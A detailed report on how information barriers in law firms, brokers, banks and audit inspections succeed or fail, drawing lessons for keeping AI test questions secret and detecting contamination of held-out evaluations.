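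In February 2026, Magistrate Judge William Porter decided to review a Washington Post reporter's seized devices himself instead of leaving the review to a filter team. According to the Associated Press' *Judge bars government from wholesale search of Washington Post reporter's seized devices* (2026), he was balancing press freedom against protecting secret information. The Justice Department appealed in March, as the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *In re search Natanson* records.

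A special master could help check for contamination, meaning test questions that appear in the training data, when the developer won't share its data and the evaluator won't share its questions. The special master, an independent person with access to both, could search the data for the questions and report only the matches. Like the search for lawyers' names, this would be quick but crude, and it would miss reworded questions.

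Blind auditors face Boggs's problem when a developer decides which internal documents are too sensitive for them to see. A list of the withheld documents would let the auditors challenge the developer's decisions. But it might also give them clues about where the fault lies, so someone outside the audit team should handle the challenges.

### Turning the wall into access rules

In *The Chinese Wall Security Policy* (1989), David Brewer and Michael Nash set out to define an ethical wall precisely enough for a computer to enforce. In their model, every file belongs to one company, and competing companies belong to the same conflict class. People may open any file at first, but what they open limits what they can open next.

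The reading rule lets a person open a file f if, for every file g they have already opened,

company(f) = company(g) or class(f) ≠ class(g)

So they can return to a company they have worked on or look at one from another class, but can never open a rival's files. Files that hold only public information are exempt, as are "sanitised" files, which are disguised so that readers cannot tell which company they describe.

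Suppose an evaluator tests models from two rival developers, Alder and Birch, and also examines security at a chip maker, Cedar. Ana has tested Alder's unreleased model, and her manager now asks her to test Birch's. Her colleague Ben has not yet opened any client's files.

| Request | Answer | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Ana reopens Alder's test logs | Allowed | She already works on Alder |
| Ana opens Birch's model | Refused | Birch competes with Alder |
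| Ana reads Cedar's security plans | Allowed | Cedar is in another class |
| Ana adds a note to Cedar's file | Refused | The note could carry Alder's secrets |
| Ben opens Birch's model | Allowed | He has seen no rival's files |
| Ben later opens Alder's logs | Refused | Alder competes with Birch |

Ana's note is refused under a second rule, on writing. Without it, Ana could put something about Alder into Cedar's file, and Ben could read it there while working on Birch. Brewer and Nash therefore let people write to a company's file only if they can't read undisguised information about any other company. But once Ana has read Cedar's plans, she can't write to Alder's file either, so she can't finish her report on Alder. The evaluator would do better to keep her off Cedar altogether.

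Because the rules bar anyone from working on two rivals, an evaluator testing models from five competing developers needs at least five testers, or 20 if each test takes a team of four. A director who wants to compare the results must rely on sanitised reports, which are hard to write when there are so few leading developers that a model's strengths may reveal who made it.

The computer can restrict access based only on what it has recorded. If Ana had come to the evaluator from a job at Alder, her history would start out empty and she could open Birch's files on her first day. Someone also has to put the companies in the right classes. LeBoeuf's access controls did not help until the firm noticed that the investment bank was a former client.

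Memory and conversation are a larger gap. Ana can't open Birch's files, but she remembers how Alder's unreleased model behaved. If Ben asks her over lunch whether Birch's score looks good, he may learn from her expression how Alder's model did. He may then mark Birch's answers more harshly, or let something slip to Birch's engineers. The access log won't show any of this, because neither of them opened a forbidden file.

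In other ways, the rules are too strict. They never expire, so Ana still can't work on Birch after Alder has released the model and everyone can test it. The English judges were more flexible about the age of the information.

To keep Ana and Ben from passing on information in conversation, the evaluator could copy Laddie's order by putting them in different buildings and forbidding them to discuss work. A ten-person institute with one office may be unable to do that. If so, it should send Birch to another evaluator. It could also ask Alder for consent, which KPMG never sought from the prince.

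## How regulators inspect and enforce information barriers

In the law-firm cases, judges had to predict whether an information barrier would work. A financial regulator can examine a barrier that has been in place for years, read messages from both sides of it and penalise the firm even if no client has complained. In the United States, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) does this for firms that trade shares and bonds.

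The SEC's main tool is Section 15(g) of the Securities Exchange Act of 1934, which covers brokers that trade for customers and, in many cases, for themselves. They must establish, maintain and enforce written policies "reasonably designed" to prevent the misuse of material nonpublic information, which is anything secret that would matter to an investor, such as a planned takeover or a customer's large unfinished order. A firm can break this law by having no policy or by ignoring a good one, and the SEC doesn't have to prove that anyone misused information. In one respect, the law is less strict than Lord Millett's test in the KPMG case, because it requires only reasonable precautions.

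### What examiners found at 19 brokers

In September 2012 the SEC's staff reported on examinations of 19 brokers. The SEC examined six of the largest firms, according to *Information Barriers at Broker-Dealers* (2012), a summary of the report by the law firm Proskauer. The New York Stock Exchange and FINRA, the brokerage industry's own regulator, examined the other 13.

Examiners began by tracing how secrets enter a firm. Most obviously, clients tell its investment bankers about planned deals. Employees may also learn secrets by sitting on another company's board or on a bankruptcy creditors' committee. Some firms did not check for trading on information from these board and committee seats.

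Firms then divide their staff. Bankers who routinely hear secrets work on the "private side", usually in separate offices, and most traders and salespeople work on the "public side". When a banker needs a trader's advice, for instance on the price of a new share issue, the firm brings that trader "over the wall" and records who learned what. Some firms kept the record but never looked closely at what the trader bought and sold afterwards.

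A compliance unit called the control room connects the two sides. Bankers tell it about each new deal, and it decides whether the information is important enough to put the company on a monitoring list, or watch list. Surveillance staff compare trades with the list and look for warning signs, such as a new account or an old one that suddenly buys a share it has never held.

Firms can't use the list to catch trades made before a company goes on it. Some firms didn't add a client until it had formally hired them, by which time their bankers might already have known about the deal. Some took a company off the list when the deal became public, though their bankers were still working on the deal and could learn more. Others decided that a piece of information was unimportant without writing down why, so examiners could not judge the decision.

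Senior executives were a harder problem. Firms describe some of them as "above the wall" because they supervise people on both sides. At some firms, these executives received confidential information without any record or monitoring, and many of them managed sales and trading. A wall can't fix this, because someone has to run the whole firm. An AI developer has the same difficulty if its research director sees question-by-question results from a held-out test and also decides what goes into the next training run. The developer can at least record what the director has seen and have someone else review the training decisions.

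Much of the contact between the two sides was informal. Firms considered these conversations too numerous to document, so they told staff what not to discuss and relied on them to report lapses. This worried the examiners, but according to Proskauer, they recommended no solution.

They also found many smaller gaps, most of which have a close equivalent in AI testing.

| What examiners looked at | Gap at some firms | Equivalent precaution for a held-out test |
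|---|---|---|
| Logs of who opened online deal files | Firms did not always keep them after the deal closed | Keep the logs for as long as the test is in use |
| Email and chat | Reviewers checked the names but not the content, or skipped chat rooms and IT staff | Search all messages for the substance of the questions |
| Offices | Glass walls, and no barrier around support staff | Include the engineers who run the test servers |
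| Job changes | Nobody routinely reviewed moves from the private to the public side | Check what testers know before they join a training team |
| Investigations of suspicious trades | The file said only that someone had reviewed the trade | Record why the evaluator accepted a suspicious score |

The SEC (2012) praised firms that limited deal files to approved people, blocked remote log-ins and prevented staff from copying files to removable drives. It also praised firms that tracked which employees had opened confidential electronic files, a control that became central to its case against Virtu.

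These examinations are good evidence of how barriers fail, because the examiners had access to the firms and their records. The examinations don't provide a failure rate, because the examiners were assessing controls rather than counting leaks, and Proskauer's summary refers to "some" or "most" firms without giving numbers.

### Merrill Lynch and Goldman Sachs

Merrill Lynch used loudspeakers called squawk boxes to broadcast large customer orders around the firm. According to the SEC, from 2002 to 2004 several of its brokers put their telephones next to the boxes so that day traders outside the firm could listen, often for the entire trading day. If a pension fund is about to buy a million shares, the price will probably rise, so a day trader who hears the order can buy first and sell at a profit. The pension fund then pays more for its shares.

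Merrill had policies against this and had told the brokers about them. However, the SEC found that Merrill had no written limits on who could listen to a squawk box, and brokers with no need for the information had one. Merrill paid a $7 million penalty in 2009, according to NYU Law's *Merrill Lynch, Pierce, Fenner & Smith Incorporated*. OpenAI's promise not to train on FrontierMath was a similar protection.

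In a second case, information leaked within Merrill. The firm opened a desk in 2003 to trade with its own money, and some brokers told the desk's traders what customers were buying and selling. The Los Angeles Times' *Merrill Lynch to pay $10 million to settle SEC case* (2011) reported that one trader replied to such a tip with an instant message about liking to do "what the smart guys are doing". The $10 million settlement also covered a separate accusation that Merrill had overcharged customers. The SEC found that Merrill had violated Section 15(g), and in this case it had evidence of actual misuse, partly because a trader had written about it in a message.

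Goldman Sachs's research analysts met its traders every week in "huddles" to share short-term trading ideas. An analyst who was about to upgrade a share might hint at this before most clients heard. In April 2012, Goldman agreed to pay $22 million to the SEC and FINRA. The SEC based its charge on the risk of such hints and on Goldman's weak controls, and did not accuse anyone of insider trading. Analysts and traders had a legitimate reason to talk, so separating them completely would have ended a useful practice along with the risk. An access log would not have helped, because analysts could give such hints from memory.

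A firm can also have the right rules but too few people to apply them. Christine Day describes Sidoti, a small broker that also advised an investment fund. Its policies banned the fund from trading certain shares, separated the divisions physically and provided for email monitoring. The SEC still found a wilful violation of Section 15(g), because Sidoti had not paid for adequate systems to monitor trades.

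### Virtu's shared passwords

Virtu Americas executed large orders for institutional investors and also traded for its own profit. It told the investors that information barriers kept its traders from accessing the investors' data.

The SEC (2023) alleged that this was untrue from January 2018 to April 2019. It said that practically anyone at the firm or its affiliates, including the traders, could open a database of customers' completed trades with one of two widely shared usernames and passwords. According to the SEC's *Virtu Financial, Inc.; Virtu Americas LLC* (2025), the records showed the customer's name, the security, whether the customer bought or sold, and the price and volume. Records of completed trades could help traders because institutions often spread a large purchase over several days. A trader who saw a fund buying on Monday could guess that it would buy more on Tuesday,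 and buy first.

Sidley's *US SEC Files Litigated Charges Against Broker-Dealer and Parent for Misleading Disclosures* (2023) lists where Virtu allegedly misled people about its information barriers: public presentations, a letter to customers, a press release, and answers to questionnaires in which customers asked how it protected their data. An evaluator that sends a developer a questionnaire about its data handling could be misled in the same way.

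Virtu's parent company, Virtu Financial (2023), said the problem arose while it was moving records from KCG, a business it had bought, into a single database. It said it had found the problem itself, tightened access and told SEC examiners about it during a routine examination in 2019. It called the access "hypothetical", said other controls had reduced the risk, and suggested that the SEC was retaliating for its criticism of proposed rules. Alston & Bird's *SEC Settles with Virtu over Customer MNPI Controls* (2025) adds that, according to the SEC, Virtu identified the weakness in August 2018 but did not fix it until April 2019.

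Virtu also stressed that there was no evidence of misuse, and the SEC did not allege any. But the SEC alleged that Virtu could not check for misuse because it didn't know which employees were opening the database. Investment Executive reported that the firm can't determine whether its traders used the information. A log of a shared account would show the same username for a clerk checking a payment and a trader looking for something to buy.

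Virtu's best evidence was the more than 30,000 documents it gave the SEC over three years, none of which, it said, pointed to misuse. This is some evidence against misuse, which might have left a message like the Merrill trader's among them. But suppose, for illustration, that a guilty trader had a 20% chance of writing anything incriminating and an innocent one had none. Finding no such message would then reduce the odds of misuse by only a fifth. Comparing the traders' purchases with customers' orders would be a stronger test, since a trader can't exploit the data without trading.

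Sidley suggests that the SEC stretched Section 15(g), because in the 2011 Merrill case the agency had alleged that traders used the information. The wording of the law favours the SEC, since the section concerns the firm's policies, and the Goldman case was already based on the risk of misuse. Requiring proof of misuse would also reward firms for keeping no records.

No court has settled what counts as reasonable safeguards under Section 15(g). At an August 2024 hearing in the SEC's suit against Virtu Financial, lawyers for both sides agreed that no earlier Section 15(g) decision was on point (National Law Review, *SEC Settles with Broker-Dealer for Policy and Procedure Violations*, 2025). The judge refused to dismiss the case, saying the court needed more evidence to decide whether Virtu's safeguards were reasonable (Scharf, *Virtu Financial Can't Cut Down SEC's Information Security Suit*,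 2024). The parties settled before he could rule on that.

Under the consent judgment of 2 December 2025, Virtu Americas admitted nothing but paid $2.5 million and came under a permanent court order not to violate Section 15(g). The SEC had also wanted the firm to give up commissions from the customers it had allegedly misled, but the settlement let the firm keep them. The SEC, whose leadership had changed since the case began, dropped its other claims, including those about the firm's statements to customers. Those claims had survived the motion to dismiss, but no court decided whether the statements were true.

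Virtu's shareholders also sued over the same statements. Bloomberg Law's *Virtu Financial Investors Advance Suit Over Trading Data Access* (2025) reported that a judge let the suit proceed in March 2025 and that the shareholders called the exposed data an "answer key".

An evaluator can avoid Virtu's problem with little effort. Before handing over any questions, it can require the developer to give every employee a separate account and to log each time someone opens the files. It can then test the log by asking an employee to open a decoy file at a recorded time and checking that the visit appears under the right name. This test would have exposed a shared password on the first day, but it would not catch someone who copies the questions from a colleague's screen.

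### Merger firewalls and their monitors

Competition authorities sometimes require an information barrier before they allow a merger. In 2010, PepsiCo bought its two largest bottlers, which also bottled and distributed many drinks for a rival, Dr Pepper Snapple. The bottlers needed to know about the rival's plans, such as forthcoming promotions, but PepsiCo's marketing staff could have used that information against Dr Pepper Snapple. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) therefore required PepsiCo to set up an information barrier, or firewall, inside the merged company to limit the rival's information to staff who needed it for bottling and distribution.

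The FTC can appoint an independent monitor to check that a company obeys such an order. The company pays the monitor, but the FTC must approve the choice, and the monitor reports to the FTC. Monitors can usually interview staff, inspect records and visit offices. They have more time than an examiner on a routine visit, and they can ask about a suspicious email while people still remember it. But they depend on the company's records, so a monitor at Virtu would have been no better able than the SEC to find out who had opened the database.

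The FTC (2017) studied the merger orders it issued between 2006 and 2012 and concluded that its remedies had protected or restored competition in the vast majority of cases. For 50 of the orders, its staff interviewed the companies involved, their competitors and their customers, and collected sales figures. They called a remedy a success if competition stayed at its pre-merger level or returned to it within two or three years.

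That is a sensible test of a merger remedy but a poor test of a firewall, because a rival's secrets could leak every week without driving it out of the market, and competition could decline for other reasons even if nothing leaked. Most of the remedies were also sales of businesses or other assets, which the FTC found worked particularly well when the buyer got a complete, operating business. The FTC was also evaluating its own remedies. The study supports selling a business outright where possible, but it offers little evidence that firewalls prevent leaks.

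Using a monitor is still worth copying. A developer could pay for the monitor, while the evaluator approves who is chosen and receives the reports. The monitor could read training logs and internal messages that the developer would never show the evaluator directly.

### The leaked list of audits

The closest match to a leaked AI test also involves KPMG, in this case its American firm. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) inspects accounting firms by choosing some of their finished audits and reading the work papers, the records of what the auditors checked. It keeps its choices secret until shortly before each inspection. The firm is like the AI system being tested, and the list of chosen audits is like the test questions.

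KPMG had done badly in earlier inspections and was under pressure to improve. It hired people from the PCAOB, including Cynthia Holder, who had led inspections there. According to Bloomberg Government's *One-time PCAOB, KPMG Exec Gets Her Fraud Convictions Thrown Out*, prosecutors said Holder passed information to KPMG before leaving the PCAOB in 2015. After she moved, she had Jeffrey Wada, a former colleague still at the PCAOB, send her details of the audits due for inspection.

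According to the SEC's *KPMG Paying $50 Million Penalty for Illicit Use of PCAOB Data* (2019), senior KPMG staff oversaw a programme to review the audits on the lists and revise some of their work papers so that inspectors would find fewer faults. KPMG had already issued its reports on those companies' accounts.

Suppose, using invented figures, that 40% of KPMG's audits had serious faults and that the firm could hide the faults in half of the faulty audits on the inspection list. Inspectors would find faults in 20% of the audits they examined and conclude that KPMG had improved, while the rate among its other audits was still 40%. Investors in the companies whose audits weren't inspected would be no better protected than before. Similarly, a developer that trains on leaked safety questions may fix its model's answers to those questions without changing the rest of the model's behaviour.

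An inspector could check for this by choosing a second group of audits on the day of the visit, too late for anyone to revise them, and comparing the two groups. With 50 audits in each and the rates above, the expected gap of 20 points is slightly more than two standard errors, which would justify an investigation. A smaller leak could easily go unnoticed. Picking both groups at random from the same pool would also avoid the unequal difficulty that weakened the FrontierMath comparison.

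KPMG said in April 2017 that an internal source had alerted it to the leak that February, and that it had then told the PCAOB and the SEC. By then KPMG had been receiving secret information for about two years. Someone who knows about a leak can expose it without statistical evidence, so an evaluator should give the developer's staff a safe way to report one.

The SEC's *Six Accountants Charged with Using Leaked Confidential PCAOB Data* (2018) announced charges against former employees of KPMG and the PCAOB. In June 2019 KPMG paid $50 million, admitted the facts and agreed to hire an independent consultant to review its ethics controls. The same settlement covered cheating on internal training exams. Some staff had shared answers. Others had lowered the pass mark by changing a number in a web link, and a few had passed with fewer than a quarter of their answers right. The PCAOB (2022) fined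 Scott Marcello, the former head of KPMG's audit business, $100,000 for failing to supervise the people involved in the leak.

The criminal cases ultimately failed. A jury convicted Wada and David Middendorf, a KPMG partner, of wire fraud and conspiracy in March 2019. Latham & Watkins' *2nd Circ Drops Fraud Charges Against Ex KPMG Exec* records sentences of nine months for Wada and a year and a day for Middendorf. But wire fraud requires a scheme to obtain money or property, and in 2022 a federal appeals court held in a different case, Blaszczak, that advance news of a government agency's planned regulation was not the agency's property.

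According to the law firm King & Spalding, the government then conceded that it had not proved the PCAOB's information was property either. In December 2023 the appeals court returned the case to the trial court for dismissal. Jarvis (2024) reported in *Ex-KPMG Exec, Ex-Oversight Staffer Get Convictions Vacated* that a judge had thrown out the convictions and guilty pleas by February 2024. The judges did not find that the leak never happened, and KPMG had already admitted the facts. The SEC's case against KPMG also rested on professional rules, which don't require the stolen information to be property.

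This distinction could affect private and government AI evaluators differently. American courts have long treated a business's confidential information as its property, so a company that sells a private test would have a fairly strong claim if someone stole the questions. A government institute's secret questions look more like the PCAOB's list, and prosecutors might fail again. The institute would do better to include in its agreement with the developer a penalty for using leaked questions and a duty to report any that reach the developer's staff.

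## What trading records show about walls inside banks

The SEC could not tell whether Virtu's traders had used their customers' data, because nobody can directly observe information passing between people on a trading floor. Economists look for trades that are hard to explain without a leak. Suppose a bank's traders keep buying shares just before good news, but only in companies that borrow from the bank. The loan officers may have known the news early, and the information barrier between them and the traders may have failed.

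Suspicious trades can also have innocent explanations. A bank that lends to chemical companies may understand the industry well, and its traders may have reacted to public news or been lucky. A good study therefore compares the suspicious trades with others that involved the same skill, news and luck but not the secret. Tuch (2014), in *Financial Conglomerates and Information Barriers*, proposed that regulators use such statistics both to detect barrier failures and to prove them.

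Two recent studies used unusually complete trading records. One found that information leaked inside German banks, while the other found no leak between currency dealers and the investment funds in the same groups.

### German banks and their borrowers

German law requires a bank to get financial information from a company before lending to it, and loan contracts commonly require the borrower to report major changes in its business. EU law still allows the bank's traders to buy and sell the borrower's shares with the bank's own money if effective internal arrangements keep the borrower's secrets from the traders.

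In *Know Your Customer*, Haselmann, Leuz and Schreiber (2023) combined confidential records of trades by 47 banks with confidential records of large loans. The July 2026 version covers about 168 million trades from 2012 to 2017 and 39,994 company events, such as profit warnings and takeovers. The paper counts a bank as a company's main lender if it was its largest lender or supplied at least a quarter of the company's loans.

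In the study, a trade counts as suspicious if the bank bought in the two weeks before good news and sold in the two weeks after it, or did the reverse around bad news. A bank that flipped a coin to choose between buying and selling, once before the news and once after, would match this pattern 25% of the time. The actual figure was 25.7%, so the banks had almost no general ability to predict company news.

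A bank's lending relationship with a main borrower raised the rate of suspicious trades before unscheduled earnings and dividend announcements by 6.2 percentage points (95% confidence interval roughly 2 to 10). The study was limited to announcements that moved the share price by more than 2% relative to the market.

On a simpler measure, whether the bank traded in the right direction before the news, the advantage was 9.2 percentage points over a base of about 50%. If traders with a tip always chose the right direction and the others guessed, a tip would raise the chance of being right from 50% to 100%, so about 18% of these trades would have followed a tip. In the other 82%, the barrier may have held, or the loan officers may have known nothing useful. The data don't distinguish between these cases, so they can't show how often the barrier failed.

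### Could it be skill?

Haselmann and colleagues point out that the banks had no clear advantage before announcements that moved the price by less than 2%, although skilled traders should find ordinary news easier to predict than surprises. This is limited evidence against skill as the explanation, because the direction of a very small price move is mostly noise, and neither skill nor a tip would help much. Scheduled earnings reports that moved prices by more than 2% are a better comparison. Traders can prepare for those, yet the banks' advantage was much smaller than for unscheduled news.

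The study also compared trading before, during and after lending relationships. If the advantage came from skill, it should continue after the loan ends, when the borrower stops sending confidential information. During the relationship, extra purchases before good news were an estimated 0.27 basis points (hundredths of a percent) of the company's shares. After it ended, the estimate was 0.03 and no longer statistically significant. But the 95% confidence interval for the later estimate reaches about 0.27, so this test alone can't rule out that the full advantage remained. Combining the periods before and after the loan gives a more precise estimate, with an upper limit of about 0.17.

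The most convincing test involves companies that the bank did not lend to. If a borrower plans to take over such a company, the bank probably knows, since it may be arranging the money, and its traders could buy the target's shares. The borrower's bank made suspicious trades in the other company's shares 19.9 percentage points more often before joint announcements of this kind, but did no better than anyone else before that company's other announcements.

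Skill at analysing the target would have shown up in both. Someone who followed the *borrower* closely might have guessed the takeover, but that advantage should also have existed outside the loan period. The joint-announcement test had only 742 observations, so the true effect could be between about 5 and 35 points.

Banks profited from the leak, earning about €400,000 more per quarter on each main borrower's shares than on other shares, where they lost a little on average. The average lending bank in the sample had 11 such borrowers, so the extra earnings came to about €4.4 million a quarter.

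### The people above the wall

A loan officer could tell a trader about a borrower directly. Information could also pass through the bank's risk managers, who must see both sides of the wall because a bank that lends heavily to a company and owns its shares could lose money on both if the company fails. German rules that implement the international Basel III standards require banks to monitor these combined risks centrally.

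Suppose a bank's trading desk has a short position in a company the bank lends to. The desk has sold borrowed shares that it must buy back later, so it loses money if the price rises. The lending side then learns that the company is about to announce excellent results. A risk manager who knows both facts may lower the limit on the short position, which forces the trader to buy shares. The bank has then bought before good news, and although the risk manager revealed nothing about the results, an alert trader may guess why the limit was lowered.

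Haselmann and colleagues had no records of these limits, so they looked at each bank's holdings 15 days before the news. Before good news, banks with short positions in a borrower bought an extra 0.81 basis points of its shares, compared with 0.16 for banks that already owned shares and 0.04 for banks with no position. Before bad news, the clear effect was selling by banks that owned shares.

This fits the risk-manager explanation, since a tighter limit can shrink a position but can't create one. As the study says, it doesn't prove that explanation. A trader who got a direct tip would also start by closing a losing bet. And a limit on losses wouldn't make a bank buy more of a share it already owned, although a better credit rating from the lending side might raise the trader's limit.

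Other evidence suggests that some traders acted deliberately. Banks tended to build suspicious positions in borrowers' shares through many small trades, and a bank's pattern of trading in a company's shares changed when it started or stopped lending to that company. The advantage disappeared before news that moved the price by more than 10%, and nearly all the insider-trading prosecutions that the German regulator described in its annual reports involved moves that large. Haselmann and colleagues read this as an attempt to avoid attention.

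That is plausible, but small trades also move the price less, which is reason enough for an informed trader to use them. Compliance staff may also guard the biggest secrets more carefully, so the barrier may have worked best where prices moved most.

### Currency dealers and their sister funds

*China Walls* (Lee, Nathan and Wang, 2024) studied nearly 21 million currency trades involving the Israeli shekel from January 2019 to March 2024. Many banking groups own both a dealer, which trades currency with customers, and investment funds. An information barrier separates the dealer from its sister funds, but not the funds from one another.

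The study began with days when a dealer made a trade in the top 0.1% of its trades by value. Such a trade suggests that the dealer had valuable information. If the dealer shared that information with a sister fund, the fund should trade more than usual that day or soon after.

The fund might also trade more because of public news, so the study compared it with unrelated funds, which would receive the same news but had no common owner with the dealer and never traded with it. The fund's trading did not rise before the dealer's large trade, as it would have if the two subscribed to the same private research and the fund sometimes acted on it first.

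A test that could not detect leaks would also find nothing, so the study tried its test on a case where information was known to flow. Earlier research had shown that dealers share information with their regular customers, so the study ran the same test on customer funds. It left out any fund that traded with the dealer on that day or in the next five days, because those trades would have automatically raised the fund's volume.

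The study also checked whether sister companies would share information if nothing stopped them, by measuring how funds reacted to a large trade by another fund in the same group. Finally, it reversed the first two tests to see how dealers reacted to a large trade by a fund. The table gives the extra trading in standard deviations of each firm's daily volume, with standard errors in brackets. For firms behind a barrier, it gives the largest rise that the study could not rule out with 95% confidence.

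| Who made the large trade | Who might receive the information | Barrier? | Extra trading |
|---|---|---|---|
| A dealer | Its sister funds | Yes | At most 0.53 |
| A dealer | Its customer funds | No | 0.76 (0.13) |
| A fund | Its sister dealer | Yes | At most 0.08 |
| A fund | Its regular dealers | No | 0.18 (0.03) |
| A fund | Its sister funds | No | 1.80 (0.25) |

The study concludes that dealers and their sister funds do not share information, but its results suggest only that less information passes between them than between dealers and their regular customers. The first test could have missed a leak about 70% as large as the customers' reaction, and the reverse test could have missed one about 45% as large as the reaction of a fund's regular dealers.

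The last row is harder to interpret because one manager may run several funds in a group and place the same order for all of them on the same day. Those trades would look like the result of shared information even though no one had passed any on, and they would reveal little about how a dealer and a fund with separate managers would act without a barrier.

The test also measures only how much a fund traded, so a fund that had planned to sell $10 million of shekels but bought $10 million after a tip would show no change. Lee and colleagues left out options because there were too few trades to study.

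### Why the two studies disagree

Lee and colleagues suggest that the period studied may explain the difference. The German data end in 2017, when the United States was still phasing in the Dodd-Frank Act, its main financial reform after the 2008 crisis. But US enforcement predates the Act, since the SEC penalised Merrill Lynch in 2009 for weak barriers.

Enforcement may still have become stricter. The shekel data can't show whether that helped, because they don't cover the years before 2019. Virtu's alleged password problem lasted until April 2019, so not every firm supervised by the SEC had fixed its barriers by the time the data begin.

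The country probably matters because a German bank could reasonably expect the financial regulator not to notice unusually good trades in its borrowers' shares. The regulator held the trading records and the central bank held the loan register, and nobody had linked the two for supervision before this study. Every banking group in the shekel study was active in the United States and so came under the SEC, although that doesn't mean the SEC checked their shekel trades.

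Germany also tightened its own rules during the study period, with a 2013 law that gave banks until July 2016 to move trading above certain thresholds into separate subsidiaries. Haselmann and colleagues found similar signs of informed trading before and after the law. The law had many exceptions and left risk management centralised, so it is a poor test of strict separation. The finding is still evidence against the idea that any tightening of the rules would have stopped the leak.

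Differences in method could explain some of the conflict between these results. The German study tests whether banks traded in the right direction before news, which can reveal a small advantage spread over thousands of trades. The shekel study tests for a jump in volume. It might miss a leak like the one in the German study if traders changed the direction of only a few trades and split them into small orders.

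The most likely explanation, though, is that the studies tested different barriers. The German barrier was between two departments of the same bank, overseen by the same risk managers, while the shekel barrier was between a dealer and a separate fund business with which it had almost no dealings. In more than five years, dealers and their sister funds traded a total of five dollars and fifty-one cents with each other. Losses in a fund that invests customers' money also fall mainly on the customers, so the group's risk managers have less reason to change the fund's limits when they learn something about a borrower.

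The secrets also differed in how long they had to be kept. News of a large currency order loses its value within days, but a loan officer may know about a takeover for weeks, which leaves much more time for a careless remark or a change of limit to reveal it.

Two earlier studies fit this explanation better than an explanation based on the year. *Do Bank-Affiliated Analysts Benefit from Lending Relationships?* (Martin and Chen, 2011) examined the earnings forecasts of analysts who worked for banks. After a bank lent to a company, its analysts' forecasts for that company became more accurate relative to their forecasts for other companies and to other analysts' forecasts for the same company. The relative drop in error was about 17% of the average error. Information from lending seems to have crossed a barrier inside these banks too.

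The improvement appeared only when the bank had arranged the loan, not when it had merely contributed money. This supports the idea of a leak, because an arranger has closer contact with the borrower. But an arranger also earns more from the borrower, so its analysts may have had more reason to study the company carefully.

*Examining the Dark Side of Financial Markets* (Griffin, Shu and Topaloglu, 2012) found little evidence that investment banks' clients traded on secrets the banks had learned through lending, share issues or takeover advice. The study was published before the Dodd-Frank reforms were fully in force, so their full implementation can't explain the result. It looked mainly at leaks to clients, so it doesn't contradict the German finding about the bank's own traders.

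A researcher could settle part of the argument by checking whether, between 2012 and 2017, investment funds owned by the same German banks also bought borrowers' shares before good news. If they did, the period or the country would become a better explanation; otherwise, the structure of the bank would matter more than the year.

### A similar test for AI evaluators

An AI evaluator who can't inspect a developer's training data could look for signs of a leak in the model's behaviour. The FrontierMath comparison did this with one model at a time, and the two groups of problems may not have been equally hard. The bank studies suggest improving the test by using the date when the secret could have leaked and by including a group that is known to have leaked.

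Suppose an evaluator writes a large set of questions and divides them at random into three groups. In January, it sends group A to a developer's current model through the API, after the developer promises zero data retention. It keeps group B on its own computers and publishes group C online with the answers. In June, the developer releases a new model, and the evaluator runs both models on all three groups.

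The old model finished training before January, so it can't have learned from any of the questions. The new model should improve by about the same amount on A and B unless the developer kept A. The estimated leak is

(new score on A − old score on A) − (new score on B − old score on B)

Group C serves the same purpose as customer funds in the shekel study. If the new model improves more on C than on B, the test can detect exposure to the questions. If it doesn't, the developer may have filtered out the published questions or the test may be too weak, so a null result for A is less reassuring. Even a clear result for C wouldn't guarantee that the test could detect a leak in A, because group C was published with answers and the API exposed only the questions.

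The number of questions needed depends on how similar the two models are. Suppose the new model solves 12% of group B that the old one failed, and fails 2% that the old one solved. Suppose also that a leak would let it solve another 10% of group A. For each question, score the change as +1, 0 or −1. The variance of these changes is then 0.13 in group B and 0.20 in group A. For an 80% chance of detecting the leak at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs about

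(1.96 + 0.84)<sup>2</sup> × (0.13 + 0.20) / 0.10<sup>2</sup> ≈ 260 questions

That is fewer than the nearly 400 per group needed to detect a ten-point leak using only one model's scores, because the old model's results account for some of the differences in difficulty.

The evaluator would also need its results for each question, a log of when it sent each question, and the date when the developer stopped collecting training data. Developers often retire or alter old models, so the evaluator should get the developer to commit in January to keeping the old model available and unchanged until June.

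This test would miss the kind of leak that risk managers may cause. An executive who sees that the model did badly on geometry in group A might tell the training team to add more geometry, without mentioning the test. Because the evaluator divided the questions at random, group B contains about as much geometry as group A, and the scores on both would rise together. Some of that gain would be real skill, but the total score would overstate the model's progress in the rest of mathematics. To check for this, the evaluator could leave a few topics out of group A and see whether the new model improves less on them.

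## Experiments on whether assessors stay blind

Medical researchers have measured directly how much an assessor's knowledge changes the assessment, because they can give information to some of the people who assess patients and withhold it from others. Economists cannot do this with a bank's traders. Similar experiments can show whether graders mark an answer differently when they know which AI system wrote it, and whether they work out which system it was when nobody tells them.

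### The same patients, judged twice

A few clinical trials use two assessors for the same patients, one who knows which patients got the new treatment and one who doesn't. *Observer bias in randomised clinical trials with binary outcomes* (Hróbjartsson, Thomsen and colleagues, 2012) analysed 21 of these trials, with 4,391 patients. The outcomes were yes-or-no, such as whether a wound had healed, and most required judgement.

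For each trial they calculated one odds ratio from the blinded assessors' judgments and another from the unblinded assessors'. The odds ratio is the odds of failure (failures divided by successes) in the treated group divided by the odds of failure in the control group. A lower ratio makes the treatment look better. On average, the unblinded assessors' odds ratio was 0.64 times the blinded assessors' (95% confidence interval 0.43 to 0.96).

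A few changed verdicts can substantially change the odds ratio. Suppose a trial has 100 patients in each group, and the blinded assessor counts 30 failures among the treated patients and 50 among the controls. The odds ratio is (30/70)/(50/50), or 0.43. If the unblinded assessor counts six of those 30 failures as successes but agrees about everyone else, the odds ratio falls to (24/76)/(50/50), or 0.32. That is 0.74 times the blinded figure, though the six patients are only 3% of the 200. Hróbjartsson and colleagues found that reclassifying 3% of patients would also have removed the difference between assessors in the median trial.

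The unblinded assessors were more lenient than the blinded ones, especially towards patients given the new treatment. They recorded 35% fewer failures in the treated groups and 18% fewer in the control groups. The two kinds of assessor still agreed on 78% of patients in the median trial, so an AI evaluator who reports only how often two graders agree could miss a serious bias.

The same team repeated the exercise in 2013 for trials that rated patients on a scale, such as one measuring the severity of an illness. *Empirical Evidence of Study Design Biases in Randomized Trials* reports their result as an exaggeration of 0.23 standard deviations (0.06 to 0.40).

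A weakness of these comparisons is that the assessors often differed in more than what they knew. For example, one might examine a wound in person while the other looked at a photograph. Every trial in the 2012 review had at least one such problem, though these problems didn't clearly affect the results. The bias also varied greatly, and in six of the 21 trials the unblinded assessor was no more favourable to the treatment than the blinded one.

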